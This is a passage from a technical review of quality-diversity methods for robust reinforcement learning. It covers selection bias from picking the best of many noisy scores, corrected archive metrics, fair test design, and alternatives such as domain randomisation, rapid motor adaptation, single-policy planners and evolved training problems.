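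SMERL used five episodes to choose a policy, while Chalumeau and colleagues used up to 102,400 on a full archive. A trial on Cully and colleagues' hexapod took about eight seconds. At that rate, five episodes would take about 40 seconds, and 102,400 would take about nine and a half days of continuous walking.

A result obtained with five trials supports a claim about deployment, because a robot that can make five attempts could follow the same procedure. But SMERL's final score leaves out any return lost during those trials and assumes that the robot can start each one afresh. If the result took 102,400 trials, it supports only the claim that some policy in the archive still works. It is roughly an upper limit on how well a robot could do by choosing from the archive, and a real robot might never find that policy.

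A working policy is easier to find when a larger share of the population works. If a share p still works, K random trials find at least one working policy with probability about 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 10%, 29 trials give a 95% chance of success, but when p is 1%, it takes about 300. A guided search such as Intelligent Trial and Error can need far fewer trials, so it makes sense to test a population together with its search method. Researchers could report the chosen policy's return after 1, 5, 20 and 100 selection episodes to cover both small and large trial budgets.

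The baselines should get the same number of trials as the population. A single policy can use trials too, for instance by testing small changes to itself, as the soft robots did in the nine-trial experiment. If only the population adapts, any gain it shows may come from adaptation rather than diversity.

### The best of many scores is too high

Suppose every policy in a population has a true return of 100 under a shift, and scores from single episodes are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 20. The highest score then rises with the number of policies tried, even though no policy is better than the others.

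| Policies tried once each | Expected excess of the highest score (standard deviations) | Expected highest score | Expected return when the winner runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 123 | 100 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 141 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 | 100 |

An archive of 1,000 identical policies would therefore appear 65% better than a single copy. Choosing the policy with one set of episodes and scoring it with another removes this bias, because the noise in the new episodes is independent of the noise that made the policy win. Kumar and colleagues did this with five new episodes, which leaves a standard error of 20/√5, or about 9 points in this example. Zahavy and colleagues' 40 new episodes would reduce it to about 3.

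Running each policy more often before choosing reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Chalumeau and colleagues reported the highest median over 100 episodes and don't describe a separate run to score the winner. The median of 100 normally distributed scores has a standard error of about 0.125 standard deviations. The winner's score would then exceed its true median by about 0.15 standard deviations on average when chosen from five equally good skills, and by about 0.41 when chosen from 1,024 equally good policies. This favours the archives slightly, but it probably can't explain their largest leads unless returns varied a lot between episodes.

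In practice policies do differ, so the highest score reflects both skill and luck. Let τ be the standard deviation of true returns across the population, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and k the number of trials per policy. If both are normal, the share of the winner's apparent lead over the population average that survives a new run is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/k).

If policies differ in true performance (τ) as much as repeated trials of one policy do (σ), a single trial each means that half of the top scorer's measured lead over the average disappears. With four trials each, 80% of the lead remains, but the same budget covers only a quarter as many policies. Suppose τ is 10 and the robot has 20 episodes. If σ is also 10, trying 20 policies once each and picking the top scorer yields a policy that is truly 13.2 points above average, while trying 5 policies four times each yields 10.4. If σ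 is 30, trying 20 policies once each yields 5.9 points, and trying 10 policies twice each yields 6.6. A large population is therefore less useful when trials are noisy, and a small one may do just as well.

### Lucky policies inside an archive

The same bias affects archives during training, because MAP-Elites judges each candidate by a single run. If 1,000 equally good candidates reach a cell, its recorded return ends up about 3.2 standard deviations too high. A later candidate whose true return is one standard deviation higher than theirs has about a 1% chance of beating that record. Descriptors are also noisy, so a policy can occupy a cell that its behaviour rarely falls in.

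To expose these errors, the benchmark suite of Flageat and colleagues calculates coverage, QD score and best return again from an archive rebuilt with the averages of 50 new runs per policy. For each of these corrected metrics,

loss = (original value − corrected value) / original value.

An archive whose QD score falls from 500 to 100 has a loss of 0.8.

The suite also includes the archive profile, a curve that shows how many policies achieve at least a given return. Its highest point is the coverage, it reaches zero just above the best return, and the area under it is proportional to the QD score. The curve can distinguish archives with the same QD score, such as one with 100 policies that each score 0.5 and one with 50 that each score 1.

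Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, recommend the median of 512 runs instead of the mean of 50. Even then, the corrected best return is the highest of many estimates, so it tends to be too high. For 1,000 equally good policies, the excess would be about 0.46 standard deviations with 50 runs and 0.18 with 512. Running the winner again in new episodes would remove this bias.

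Gradient-based training seems to reduce the problem at its source. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) trained archives for four simulated robots whose joints started each episode in slightly random positions. They repeated each experiment 20 times and used 50 runs per policy for the corrected metrics. PGA-MAP-Elites lost less than 20% of its best return on every robot, and less than 5% on the half-cheetah and the ant. Ordinary MAP-Elites lost significantly more on all four. PGA-MAP-Elites also had the highest corrected QD score, although it too fills cells based on a single evaluation of each policy.

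The likely reason is that its critic learns from many episodes and from slightly perturbed actions, so its gradient favours behaviour that works repeatedly. Losses rose when the researchers replaced all gradient steps with random mutation. But a low loss isn't a sufficient goal, because an archive with one slow, perfectly consistent policy would have no loss. ME-ES, which runs each new policy 30 times before offering it to the archive, had the lowest QD-score losses in the comparison but a lower corrected QD score than PGA-MAP-Elites.

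*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) presents ARIA, an algorithm that repairs an archive after training by improving each policy with evolution strategies. ARIA ranks variants that land in the intended cell above those that miss it, and orders those inside the cell by return. It then works outwards from filled cells to their empty neighbours. The researchers judge the results by corrected QD score and by a probability score, which adds up each policy's chance of landing in its own cell. Both scores have a maximum of 1,024, the number of cells.

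| Method | Ant, QD score | Ant, probability score | Walker, QD score | Walker, probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 118 | 13 | 67 | 20 |
| MAP-Elites, 32 runs per candidate | 307 | 33 | 169 | 124 |
| ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites archive | 766 | 454 | 81 | 562 |
| ARIA, starting from a PGA-MAP-Elites archive | 679 | 414 | 181 | 634 |
| ARIA, starting from one policy | 581 | 280 | 248 | 467 |

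MAP-Elites still favoured lucky policies when it was given more evaluations. On the ant it had 430 million, as many as the most computationally intensive version of ARIA, and its policies still almost never repeated the behaviour for which they had been stored. The walker results also show that greater consistency does not always bring the highest quality. ARIA made the MAP-Elites archive far more consistent there, but its QD score stayed below that of the version that ran each candidate 32 times. ARIA also needs many evaluations, whereas building the original ant archive took only 2 million.

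Other algorithms check policies during training, with different limitations. Running each candidate several times before it enters the archive improves the first estimate, but *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) points out that the policy is not checked again once it is stored. Archive-Sampling reruns every stored policy in each generation. Adaptive-Sampling reruns a stored policy only when a new candidate competes for its place, and it is hard to run in parallel. Deep-Grid avoids extra runs by keeping several policies in each cell and treating them as samples of one another, an assumption that worked badly for large networks in the PGA-MAP-Elites study.

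### A consistent policy need not be robust

*Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reproducibility from robustness. A reproducible policy behaves consistently over repeated runs in the training environment, including its ordinary noise, while a robust policy still works under variations that training did not include. A robot that crosses the training floor the same way every time may fall every time on ice. Corrected metrics therefore show whether an archive's policies perform as recorded in the training environment, but not whether any of them will work when conditions change.

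Reproducibility can also cost return. A fast gait may fall more often than a slow one, and neither is better for every purpose. Flageat and colleagues therefore ask the user how much return, δ_f, an improvement of δ_r in consistency is worth. A new policy replaces the occupant of its cell if any of these conditions holds:

- its return is higher by at least δ_f;
- its return and its consistency are both at least as good;
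- its return is lower by at most δ_f, but its consistency is better by at least δ_r.

For the walker, δ_f is 260 and δ_r is 0.04, and consistency is measured by the standard deviation of foot contact. Suppose a stored gait has a return of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A new gait with a return of 800 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would replace it, because its return is 200 points lower and its consistency is better by 0.05. If the user can't state a preference in advance, another version keeps several compromises in each cell.

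On the walker and a simulated hexapod, these algorithms achieved higher corrected QD scores than existing methods that evaluate candidates equally often, even though the aim was only to respect the user's preference. The ant was an exception, because the versions that ran every candidate 32 times got stuck with a few policies. Flageat and colleagues suspect that reliable gaits are rare and that the search has to reach them through gaits that often fall, which strict checks discard. Versions that kept such gaits for a while could do better. Too much emphasis on consistency during training can therefore reduce the variety that a population is supposed to provide.

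Small artificial tasks help separate these effects. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (Flageat, Grillotti and Cully, 2023) offers eight, all based on a simple simulated arm. The trade-off study adds four more. In one of them, policies of intermediate quality are inconsistent, so an algorithm that requires each new policy to improve both return and consistency gets stuck.

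### Measures that disagree

Even when returns are known exactly, two reasonable measures can rank populations differently. The next table gives invented returns for two populations of four policies each. The policies in population A each behave differently, while those in population B all behave alike.

| Policy | Cell | No shift | Mild shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
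| A2 | 2 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| A3 | 3 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| A4 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B1 | 1 | 100 | 75 | 40 |
| B2 | 1 | 95 | 70 | 35 |
| B3 | 1 | 95 | 65 | 35 |
| B4 | 1 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Common measures split evenly between them.

| Measure | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member, strong shift | 60 | 40 | A |
| Mean, strong shift | 20 | 35 | B |
| Policies with a return of at least 30, strong shift | 1 | 4 | B |
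| Area under the best member's curve, all three conditions | 140 | 145 | B |
| Best policy from training, strong shift | 0 | 40 | B |
| Coverage before the shift | 4 | 1 | A |
| QD score before the shift, without rescaling | 220 | 100 | A |
| Vendi Score before the shift | 4 | 1 | A |

The best member gives the result of a search that always succeeds. The mean gives the expected result of picking a policy blindly. Real budgets lie between the two, and the budget can decide which population wins. If the robot tries randomly chosen policies under the strong shift and keeps the best, the expected returns are:

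| Policies tried | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 47.5 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 |

Population B is the safer choice for a robot with one or two trials, and population A is safer with three or four. Comparing the populations by their best member or their mean would not show this crossover.

The other measures also depend on the evaluator's choices. The area under the curve weights all shifts in the tested range equally, so adding many mild shifts favours a population that handles mild shifts well. The count above a threshold depends on the threshold chosen. At 30, B has four members above it and A has one, but at 50, A has one and B has none. The count also grows with population size, so the share above the threshold is usually more informative. An archive profile measured after the shift would show this share at every threshold.

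The last three rows of measures are diversity scores from the unaltered environment. Coverage and QD score change with the size of the cells, since a coarser grid could put A1 and A2 together. The Vendi Score avoids cells by using the similarity between every pair of policies. With n policies, it divides the n × n matrix of similarities by n, finds the eigenvalues λ_i, and computes

exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i).

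Four completely different policies have four eigenvalues of ¼, which gives 4. Four identical policies have one eigenvalue of 1 and three of 0, which gives 1.

The Vendi Score ignores returns, so useless variety can raise it. Hedayatian and colleagues first discard policies that earn less than 10% of the best return on the task. They raise the limit to 25% for the ant, because a robot can pass the 10% limit by standing still in various poses and collecting the reward for staying upright. In the invented example, policy A4 would pass at 10% but fail at 25%, which would cut A's score from 4 to 3. A filter that is sensible before a shift can still remove a policy that becomes useful afterwards, because return in training poorly predicts which policies will survive the shift.

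### Does diversity predict performance under a shift?

Coverage, QD score and the Vendi Score are easy to calculate because they don't require altered environments. They are evidence of robustness only if populations with higher scores also do better after a shift. The shift experiments were not designed to test this, but a rough check using their figures gives a discouraging result.

In the experiments of Chalumeau and colleagues, PGA-MAP-Elites and MAP-Elites had almost the same QD score on the ant, 919,000 and 908,000, but MAP-Elites did clearly worse when gravity or leg strength changed by less than half. SMERL with the DIAYN bonus scored only 62,000 but did about as well as PGA-MAP-Elites under those changes. High scores went with better results only under larger changes, where the high-scoring methods' longer training and wider choice of policies may also explain their lead.

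The result is similar for the Vendi Score in the AutoQD experiment on BipedalWalker. Across the six methods, the Vendi Score's rank correlation with the area under the curve is 0.49 for friction and 0.54 for mass. The best return before the change has higher correlations, 0.83 and 0.77. With only six methods, none of these correlations is statistically reliable, but they give no reason to prefer diversity to return as a predictor.

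*Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared archive scores with success on later tasks. The researchers trained archives, froze them, and requested policies that travel a given distance with a given speed and amount of foot contact. If the chosen policy failed, the method could try one backup. They removed parts of their algorithm one at a time and tested each version on a one-legged hopper. The table orders the versions by coverage.

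| Version | Coverage (%) | QD score | Mean return | Success with one backup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16.2 | 362,000 | 1,719 | 100.0 |
| Policies to refine chosen by return alone | 14.2 | 204,000 | 667 | 74.7 |
| One critic for all policies | 12.2 | 144,000 | 429 | 70.9 |
| No variation in network structure | 11.2 | 163,000 | 682 | 74.7 |
| Shared experience for refinement | 10.7 | 257,000 | 1,277 | 80.9 |
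| No reward for unusual critic estimates | 8.6 | 187,000 | 1,012 | 80.9 |

The full method is best on every measure, but among the five reduced versions, the two with the lowest coverage succeeded most often. Versions with higher mean returns never had lower success rates, so a filled cell evidently helps little if the policy in it is weak.

This experiment varied the user's requests but not the robot's physics, and it tested versions of one algorithm on one robot. The requests also used the same two quantities that defined the archive's cells, which should have favoured coverage as a predictor. The paper's numbers need some caution because its main results list exactly the same best return and standard deviation for PGA-MAP-Elites on two different robots.

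Testing whether diversity itself predicts robustness would require varying diversity while holding return steady. RePPO's repulsion limit is convenient for this because, over part of its range, it changed the humanoid's diversity with little effect on mean return. Researchers could train many populations across that range and test them under the same shifts to see whether the extra diversity helps. If it helped only when the descriptor measured something the shift disrupts, that would support the argument that policies need to fail for different reasons.

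### A fair test

A comparison between a diverse population and ordinary training has to rule out more training, more trials and more luck as explanations. One workable design for a simulated robot divides the work between two groups of people:

1. The testers choose the shifts before any training starts, for example ten strengths each of altered friction, body mass, motor failure and obstacle height. They train a reference policy in each altered environment to confirm that the task is still solvable.
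2. The trainers choose the descriptor, the population size and all other settings without seeing the list. They may tune on the original environment or on separate development shifts.
3. Every method trains for the same number of environment steps.
4. In each altered environment, every method gets the same selection budgets, such as 1, 5 and 20 episodes. The chosen policy then runs in 100 new episodes, and only these count towards its final score.
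5. The groups repeat the whole procedure with enough training seeds and publish the returns for every shift, including those where all methods failed.

Keeping the test shifts secret matters because someone who knows them can choose a descriptor to match, such as foot contact if a leg will break or final position if the goal will move. That is legitimate engineering when the likely failure is known, but it doesn't show that diversity protects against unexpected shifts. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in their QD scores, since MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites train with the same descriptors that the scores use. Where they could, they gave the skill methods the same information.

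Comparing methods at equal training requires counting every episode that influences the result, including repeated evaluations. Flageat and Cully propose fixing the number of evaluations per generation. With 16,384 evaluations, ordinary MAP-Elites can try that many new policies, while a version that runs each candidate 32 times can try only 512. Archive-Sampling can try 14,336 if it uses the other 2,048 evaluations to check stored policies. Comparing methods at equal computing time instead shows which is more practical on particular hardware. A study can report both comparisons, but equal time alone can hide a large difference in experience, as it did when PGA-MAP-Elites trained for many times more steps than the skill methods.

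The test also needs the two baselines that most of the shift experiments lacked. One is a single reward-only policy given the whole training budget. The other is the same number of reward-only policies as in the population, each trained from an independent seed. Setting the repulsion in RePPO to zero is a clean way to train them.

Copies of the policy saved during one ordinary training run would make a third baseline, which would take almost no extra compute to produce. Chalumeau and colleagues and the PGA-MAP-Elites study both stored intermediate policies from methods without archives to calculate QD scores, and researchers could run the shift tests on such a collection too.

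Zuo and colleagues included TD3 and soft actor-critic as baselines, treating each as a collection with one policy. These baselines show whether a single policy can satisfy varied requests. But because neither has a backup policy to try, comparing a diverse collection with them can't separate the benefit of diversity from the benefit of having a second policy.

The sample size for comparing training algorithms is the number of separate training runs, each with its own seed. A thousand policies from one run, or a thousand test episodes, still form one sample of what the algorithm produces. With few runs per method, the difference between two methods must be large for an ordinary two-sided t-test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

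| Training runs per method | Detectable difference (standard deviations between runs) |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 3.1 |
| 5 | about 2.0 |
| 10 | about 1.3 |
| 20 | about 0.9 |

SMERL and AutoQD used three runs, and Chalumeau and colleagues used five, so moderate differences in those experiments could easily be due to chance. Testing many shifts separately increases this risk, because some comparisons will look significant by accident. Testers can limit it by naming one main result in advance, such as the average return over all solvable shifts after five selection episodes.

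## Is it better to vary the policies or the training environments?

The main alternative to a collection of policies is a single policy trained in many environments. If training includes slippery floors, heavy loads and weak motors, the policy can learn to cope with them, and the robot doesn't have to try several policies after a change. One recent policy kept real robots walking after damage that its training had not included. But somebody has to build all those environments, whereas a collection of policies can be trained in just one.

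### Average, worst case and regret

Domain randomisation changes the simulator at random, for example by drawing new values for friction and body mass, and trains one policy to maximise its average return:

max over π of E_{M∼p}[ J_M(π) ].

The designer chooses p, the distribution of environments. Adversarial training instead searches a set S for the environments in which the policy does worst, as SMERL's adversarial baseline did with pushes, and trains the policy to do better there:

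max over π of [ min over M in S of J_M(π) ].

A third version uses regret. With J*_M for the best possible return in environment M, it looks for

min over π of [ max over M in S of ( J*_M − J_M(π) ) ].

All three formulas require the agent to commit to one policy before anyone knows which environment will occur, while SMERL's formula lets the agent choose one afterwards. The table gives invented returns for three gaits on two floors.

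| Gait | Dry floor | Icy floor | Average, 90% dry | Average, 50% dry | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 10 | 91 | 55 | 10 | 60 |
| Cautious | 60 | 55 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 55 | 40 |
| Ice | 20 | 70 | 25 | 45 | 20 | 80 |

Domain randomisation favours the fast gait if 90% of training floors are dry, but the cautious gait if half are icy. The other two rules favour the cautious gait whatever the mix of floors. A robot that stores both the fast gait and the ice gait can earn 100 on the dry floor and 70 on the icy one after trying both.

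The environments also have to be useful for learning. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) points out that domain randomisation often produces trivial or unsolvable tasks, and that an adversary tends to make tasks too hard unless something constrains it. If the adversary could put the robot in front of a vertical wall, every gait would score 0 in the worst case and the policy would learn nothing. An adversary that maximises regret would avoid the wall, because no policy can do better there and the regret is 0.

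In games, the opponent is part of the environment. Samvelyan's MAESTRO trains an agent on the pairs of level and opponent where its regret is highest. It searches for pairs because the level and opponent that are hardest when judged separately may not be the hardest combination.

### Recognising the conditions while walking

A robot that can tell which floor it is on has no need for the cautious compromise. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, a different team from the one behind SMERL, criticise domain randomisation for producing overly conservative policies. Their alternative, rapid motor adaptation, still trains in randomised simulations but adds a network that infers the current conditions:

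1. Train a base policy in simulation under random friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. An encoder compresses 17 numbers that describe these conditions into eight, called z, and the policy receives z along with the robot's state and its previous action.
2. Train a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the module also learns from clumsy walking.
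3. On the real robot, update the estimate of z ten times a second and choose new joint positions a hundred times a second. The networks' weights stay fixed.

The module can work because the same command moves a joint differently when the load or the floor changes. It doesn't need to identify the cause, because a heavy load and weak motors can share a value of z if they affect the robot's movement in the same way and require the same response.

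SMERL has to run whole episodes to find the best value of its latent input. Rapid motor adaptation can estimate its latent input in under a second because its training data pair each set of conditions with the right value. Rapid motor adaptation is a practical example of the policies with memory that Ghosh and colleagues recommend.

Kumar and colleagues tested the resulting policy on a 12 kg four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. The robot never failed in their trials on sand, mud, tall grass, hiking trails and a dirt pile. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% when walking down stairs on a trail. The simulator had included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. However, motor strength varied by only 10% up or down during training, so these trials give little evidence of how the robot would cope with a motor that stops working.

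The base policy also learns with correct values of z but has to act on the module's imperfect estimates. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a stage that trains the policy further on those estimates. The resulting controller let Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot, walk on foam and slippery ground and tow a load without further training in the real world.

### Damaged legs and unfamiliar bodies

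In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels, and it can control robots whose bodies were not in its training set. The policy is a transformer that can draw on up to 18 seconds of experience. This memory persists when the robot falls and starts again, and training rewards the total return over several attempts, so the policy can learn to use information from an early fall in later attempts.

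They tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average and the result for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints.

| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
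| Short memory, but given the body's measurements | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Older type of recurrent network (GRU), trained the same way | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Specialist trained on the test robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The damage tests used real robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a walking quadruped, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds. When they removed the lower legs, the robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began to swing its thighs widely enough to move. Training had included neither kind of body. Liu and colleagues give no success rates for these tests, so it isn't clear how reliably the robot recovers. Training took 500 times as much computation as training a specialist for one robot.

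Other recent work suggests that a single network is not always the best way to use varied training. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary PPO policy with a set of experts on a simulated Unitree Go2. Both were trained on four conditions: no failure, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg, and two failed hind legs. With the experts, a network detects which legs have failed and activates the expert for that condition.

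The two systems did about equally well on an undamaged robot. The experts did better when one leg failed, and their lead was largest when two failed and the robot had to drag its body along the ground. Experts with 32 units per layer roughly matched a single policy with 128. Turrisi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of storing trotting and dragging in the same weights, the same problem Grillotti and colleagues suspected in URSA.

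Specialisation leaves each expert with less training data, because it learns only from the robots with its own kind of damage. With 16,384 simulated robots and four conditions, each expert gets about 4,096 robots, and every added condition would reduce that number. The experts also cover only the failures that the designers listed.

*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) trained a single policy to imitate four simulated experts, one for the intact quadruped and three for robots missing one, two or four limbs. The policy was then tested on the physical robot with three injuries that were absent from its training: one hind leg cut at a random point, both hind legs gone, and only a single module left. The robot moved further with this policy than with the original controller after each injury, and there was no significant difference between the two without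 damage. The comparison shows the value of training for damage, but it didn't include an archive.

### The case against archives

Batra, Tjanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity for Robot Learning*, object that many archives are used for problems that one policy could solve. Several of them also developed PPGA, so the criticism comes from within the field. In a common benchmark, a simulated ant learns one policy for each place it can reach in a maze. The archive may contain thousands of networks that each learned to walk separately, and none of them is likely to work in a different maze.

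Batra and colleagues trained one policy to walk to any nearby point, and combined it with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths:

1. Treat each cell of the archive as a place, linked to its neighbours on all sides, including the diagonals.
2. Starting from the ant's initial cell, run the policy towards each neighbouring cell.
3. Keep the link if the ant arrives before a time limit. A wall makes it fail.
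4. Continue outwards, always from the reachable cell with the shortest known path.

The planner finds a route to every cell it could reach, and all routes use the same network. The researchers compared this with archive methods on a small trap and a larger maze, running each solution 50 times. DCG-ME is the earlier form of DCRL-MAP-Elites. Position error is the average distance between the ant's intended and actual final positions.

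| Method | Coverage, trap | Position error, trap | Coverage, maze | Position error, maze | QD score, maze (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy with planner | 42.9% | 0.39 | 54.3% | 0.52 | 2.91 |
| DCG-ME, archive | 39.1% | 3.54 | 45.8% | 5.98 | 3.39 |
| DCG-ME, distilled policy | 20.4% | 16.57 | 10.4% | 13.09 | 0.64 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | 22.1% | 14.72 | 33.3% | 7.52 | 2.48 |
| QD-PG | 24.4% | 14.45 | 41.9% | 6.37 | 2.90 |

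The single policy with a planner had the best coverage and by far the smallest errors, though DCG-ME's archive had a higher QD score in the maze. Training the policy took 6 minutes and planning took 30, while DCG-ME took 15 hours in the maze on a different graphics card. A new maze requires only new planning.

This is a strong argument against archives that store destinations. It also weakens the case for using one when the goal moves, as Pierrot and colleagues did, because the planner already has a route to every reachable cell. But replanning for a new maze takes half an hour of simulated attempts, so a physical robot would need a simulator of that maze or a lot of time.

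The argument doesn't extend easily to archives of gaits. A planner can reach a distant place by walking through neighbouring ones, but it can't reach a gait that way, because neighbouring patterns of foot contact are different ways of walking. Batra and colleagues suggest that a model of the robot's dynamics might one day predict how to produce any gait, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test damage or altered physics. If the ant lost a leg, the one walking policy might fail on every link at once.

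The table also shows that replacing an archive with a single network can reduce coverage. DCG-ME's distilled policy covered only about half as much of the trap as its archive did, and less than a quarter as much of the maze. The planner succeeded because it divided a long route into short, similar steps, which a single network for whole routes doesn't do.

### Do archives avoid having to foresee the change?

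The usual argument for archives is that they need no list of changes in advance. With domain randomisation, somebody has to decide which parts of the simulator to vary and by how much. Cully and colleagues' hexapod, by contrast, recovered from several leg injuries using archives built with only an intact robot.

Varying the policies has the advantage that the designer doesn't have to list possible changes in advance, but the advantage is limited because choosing a descriptor also involves a guess about what will change. A descriptor based on foot contact suits leg injuries, but it wouldn't help an agent whose camera has moved. The designer still has to list useful differences between policies, though that list may be shorter. Varying the training environments can also prepare agents for unlisted changes. LocoFormer's robots recovered from injuries that nobody had listed, although they needed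 very broad training to do so.

The argument for varying the policies is strongest when there is only one environment to train in. A robot that learns directly in the real world can't try 100,000 bodies, and a simulator may not model the relevant change. Rapid motor adaptation can't be used with only one environment, because its adaptation module learns by comparing different conditions.

### A line of policies

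Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer (2021), in *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a middle course for this situation. They train in one environment and need neither a descriptor nor thousands of networks. Their method learns two sets of network weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and treats every point on the line between them as a policy:

θ(z) = zθ₁ + (1 − z)θ₂, with z between 0 and 1.

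During training, the algorithm draws random values of z, runs the corresponding policies and adjusts both ends of the line to maximise

E_z[ J(θ(z)) ] − β cos²(θ₁, θ₂).

The first term trains every policy on the line to do the task well. The second keeps the two ends from becoming identical, and it is zero when their weight vectors are at right angles. At test time, the agent tries evenly spaced values of z and keeps the best.

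The idea is that policies with different weights may rely on different information. Suppose two sensors report the same thing in training, and one later fails. A policy that relied on that one stops working, but another policy on the line may have relied on the other sensor.

Gaya and colleagues tested this on several tasks, altering features such as gravity, friction, body shape and sensors. The table shows average returns over ten training seeds, with ten policies tried for every method except the single policy.

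| Method | Half-cheetah (16 variations) | Ant (15) | CartPole (6) | Procgen games (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 7,697 | 3,338 | 143.4 | 11.09 |
| Line of policies | 10,589 | 4,031 | 149.9 | 16.38 |
| DIAYN + reward | 9,680 | 3,759 | 168.1 | 11.45 |
| Continuous latent input | 9,547 | 4,020 | not tested | not tested |

The line did best on the half-cheetah and the Procgen games, and on the ant it matched a method that conditions one network on a continuous latent input. The comparison was fairly strict, because the rival diversity methods used whichever bonus weight worked best on the test environments, while the line kept its weight, β, at 1. The researchers also tried choosing among independently trained policies, a baseline that most shift experiments lack. This did worse than the line and needed n times as much training data for n policies.

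A few trials were enough on the ant, where the average return was 4,035 after trying five policies and 4,174 after trying twenty. Different variations of the half-cheetah favoured different points on the line, so the result did not depend on one robust policy. Adding a third set of weights brought no consistent improvement.

The line also suggests an answer to the problem from Pong, where a descriptor can't separate two policies that behave identically in training. In the training environment, a classifier could tell which of five policies on the line had produced a trajectory 82% of the time, compared with 100% for DIAYN + reward. The figure for the line rose to 87% in the altered environments, so its policies became somewhat more distinct when conditions changed, which is when differences are useful.

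Different weights don't guarantee different behaviour. For example, reordering the units inside a network changes its weights but not its output. The penalty was also always easy to satisfy. The method can produce useful differences in behaviour, but it isn't designed to produce any particular one.

### Searching for situations in which an agent fails

Quality-diversity search can also vary the environments. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used it to find weaknesses in TiZero, a football-playing system that had trained for 45 days. Their method, MADRID, stores starting positions instead of policies. It sorts them into an archive of 8,160 cells by which of 160 regions of the pitch the ball is in and which of 51 reference policies TiZero plays against. The reference policies are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and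 three simple built-in bots.

MADRID moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and keeps a new starting position if it causes TiZero more regret than the one already in the cell. The regret estimate is

V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

V is the first side's average result over four short games against the second side, counting a goal scored as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. If the reference policy always scores from a position but no goal is scored when TiZero plays itself, the estimate is 1. A positive estimate suggests that the task remains solvable, because another policy did better from the same position. A positive estimate therefore fits the definition of brittleness more closely than a low score alone.

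A nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, and the reference policy scored about 70% of the time. On random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies. Some of the measured regret is probably luck, since each estimate comes from four games and the archive keeps the highest estimates. But TiZero also made recognisable mistakes in the videos, passing to players who were clearly offside, shooting into its own goal, and failing to tackle opponents who moved slowly with the ball.

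These positions are a diverse test set, which standard matches had not provided. Samvelyan and colleagues did not train TiZero on them, leaving that to future work, so MADRID shows where the agent is brittle but not whether this kind of search can make it less brittle.

### Evolving the training problems

DéjàQ does train on what it finds. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, evolved mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. A MAP-Elites archive sorts the problems by setting, such as professional or environmental, and scores them by learnability:

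l(x) = p(x) (1 − p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the model solves problem x. Learnability is 0 for problems that the model always or never solves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it solves half its attempts. The model creates new problems itself by changing the setting, adding irrelevant details or altering the mathematics, and it trains on the archive as the archive evolves.

The main baseline was domain randomisation, which filled in a fixed set of problem templates with random values. The "resampling" version chose problems by learnability but used only those templates. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first two tests resemble the training problems, and the last two don't.

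| Training | Symbolic | Symbolic with two extra clauses | MATH-500 | Creative problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.0 | 62.6 | 68.0 | 86.6 |
| Domain randomisation | 85.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 | 81.6 |
| Resampling | 87.6 | 46.4 | 63.2 | 79.6 |
| DéjàQ, new settings only | 94.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 |
| DéjàQ, all changes | 94.1 | 65.5 | 69.6 | 89.0 |

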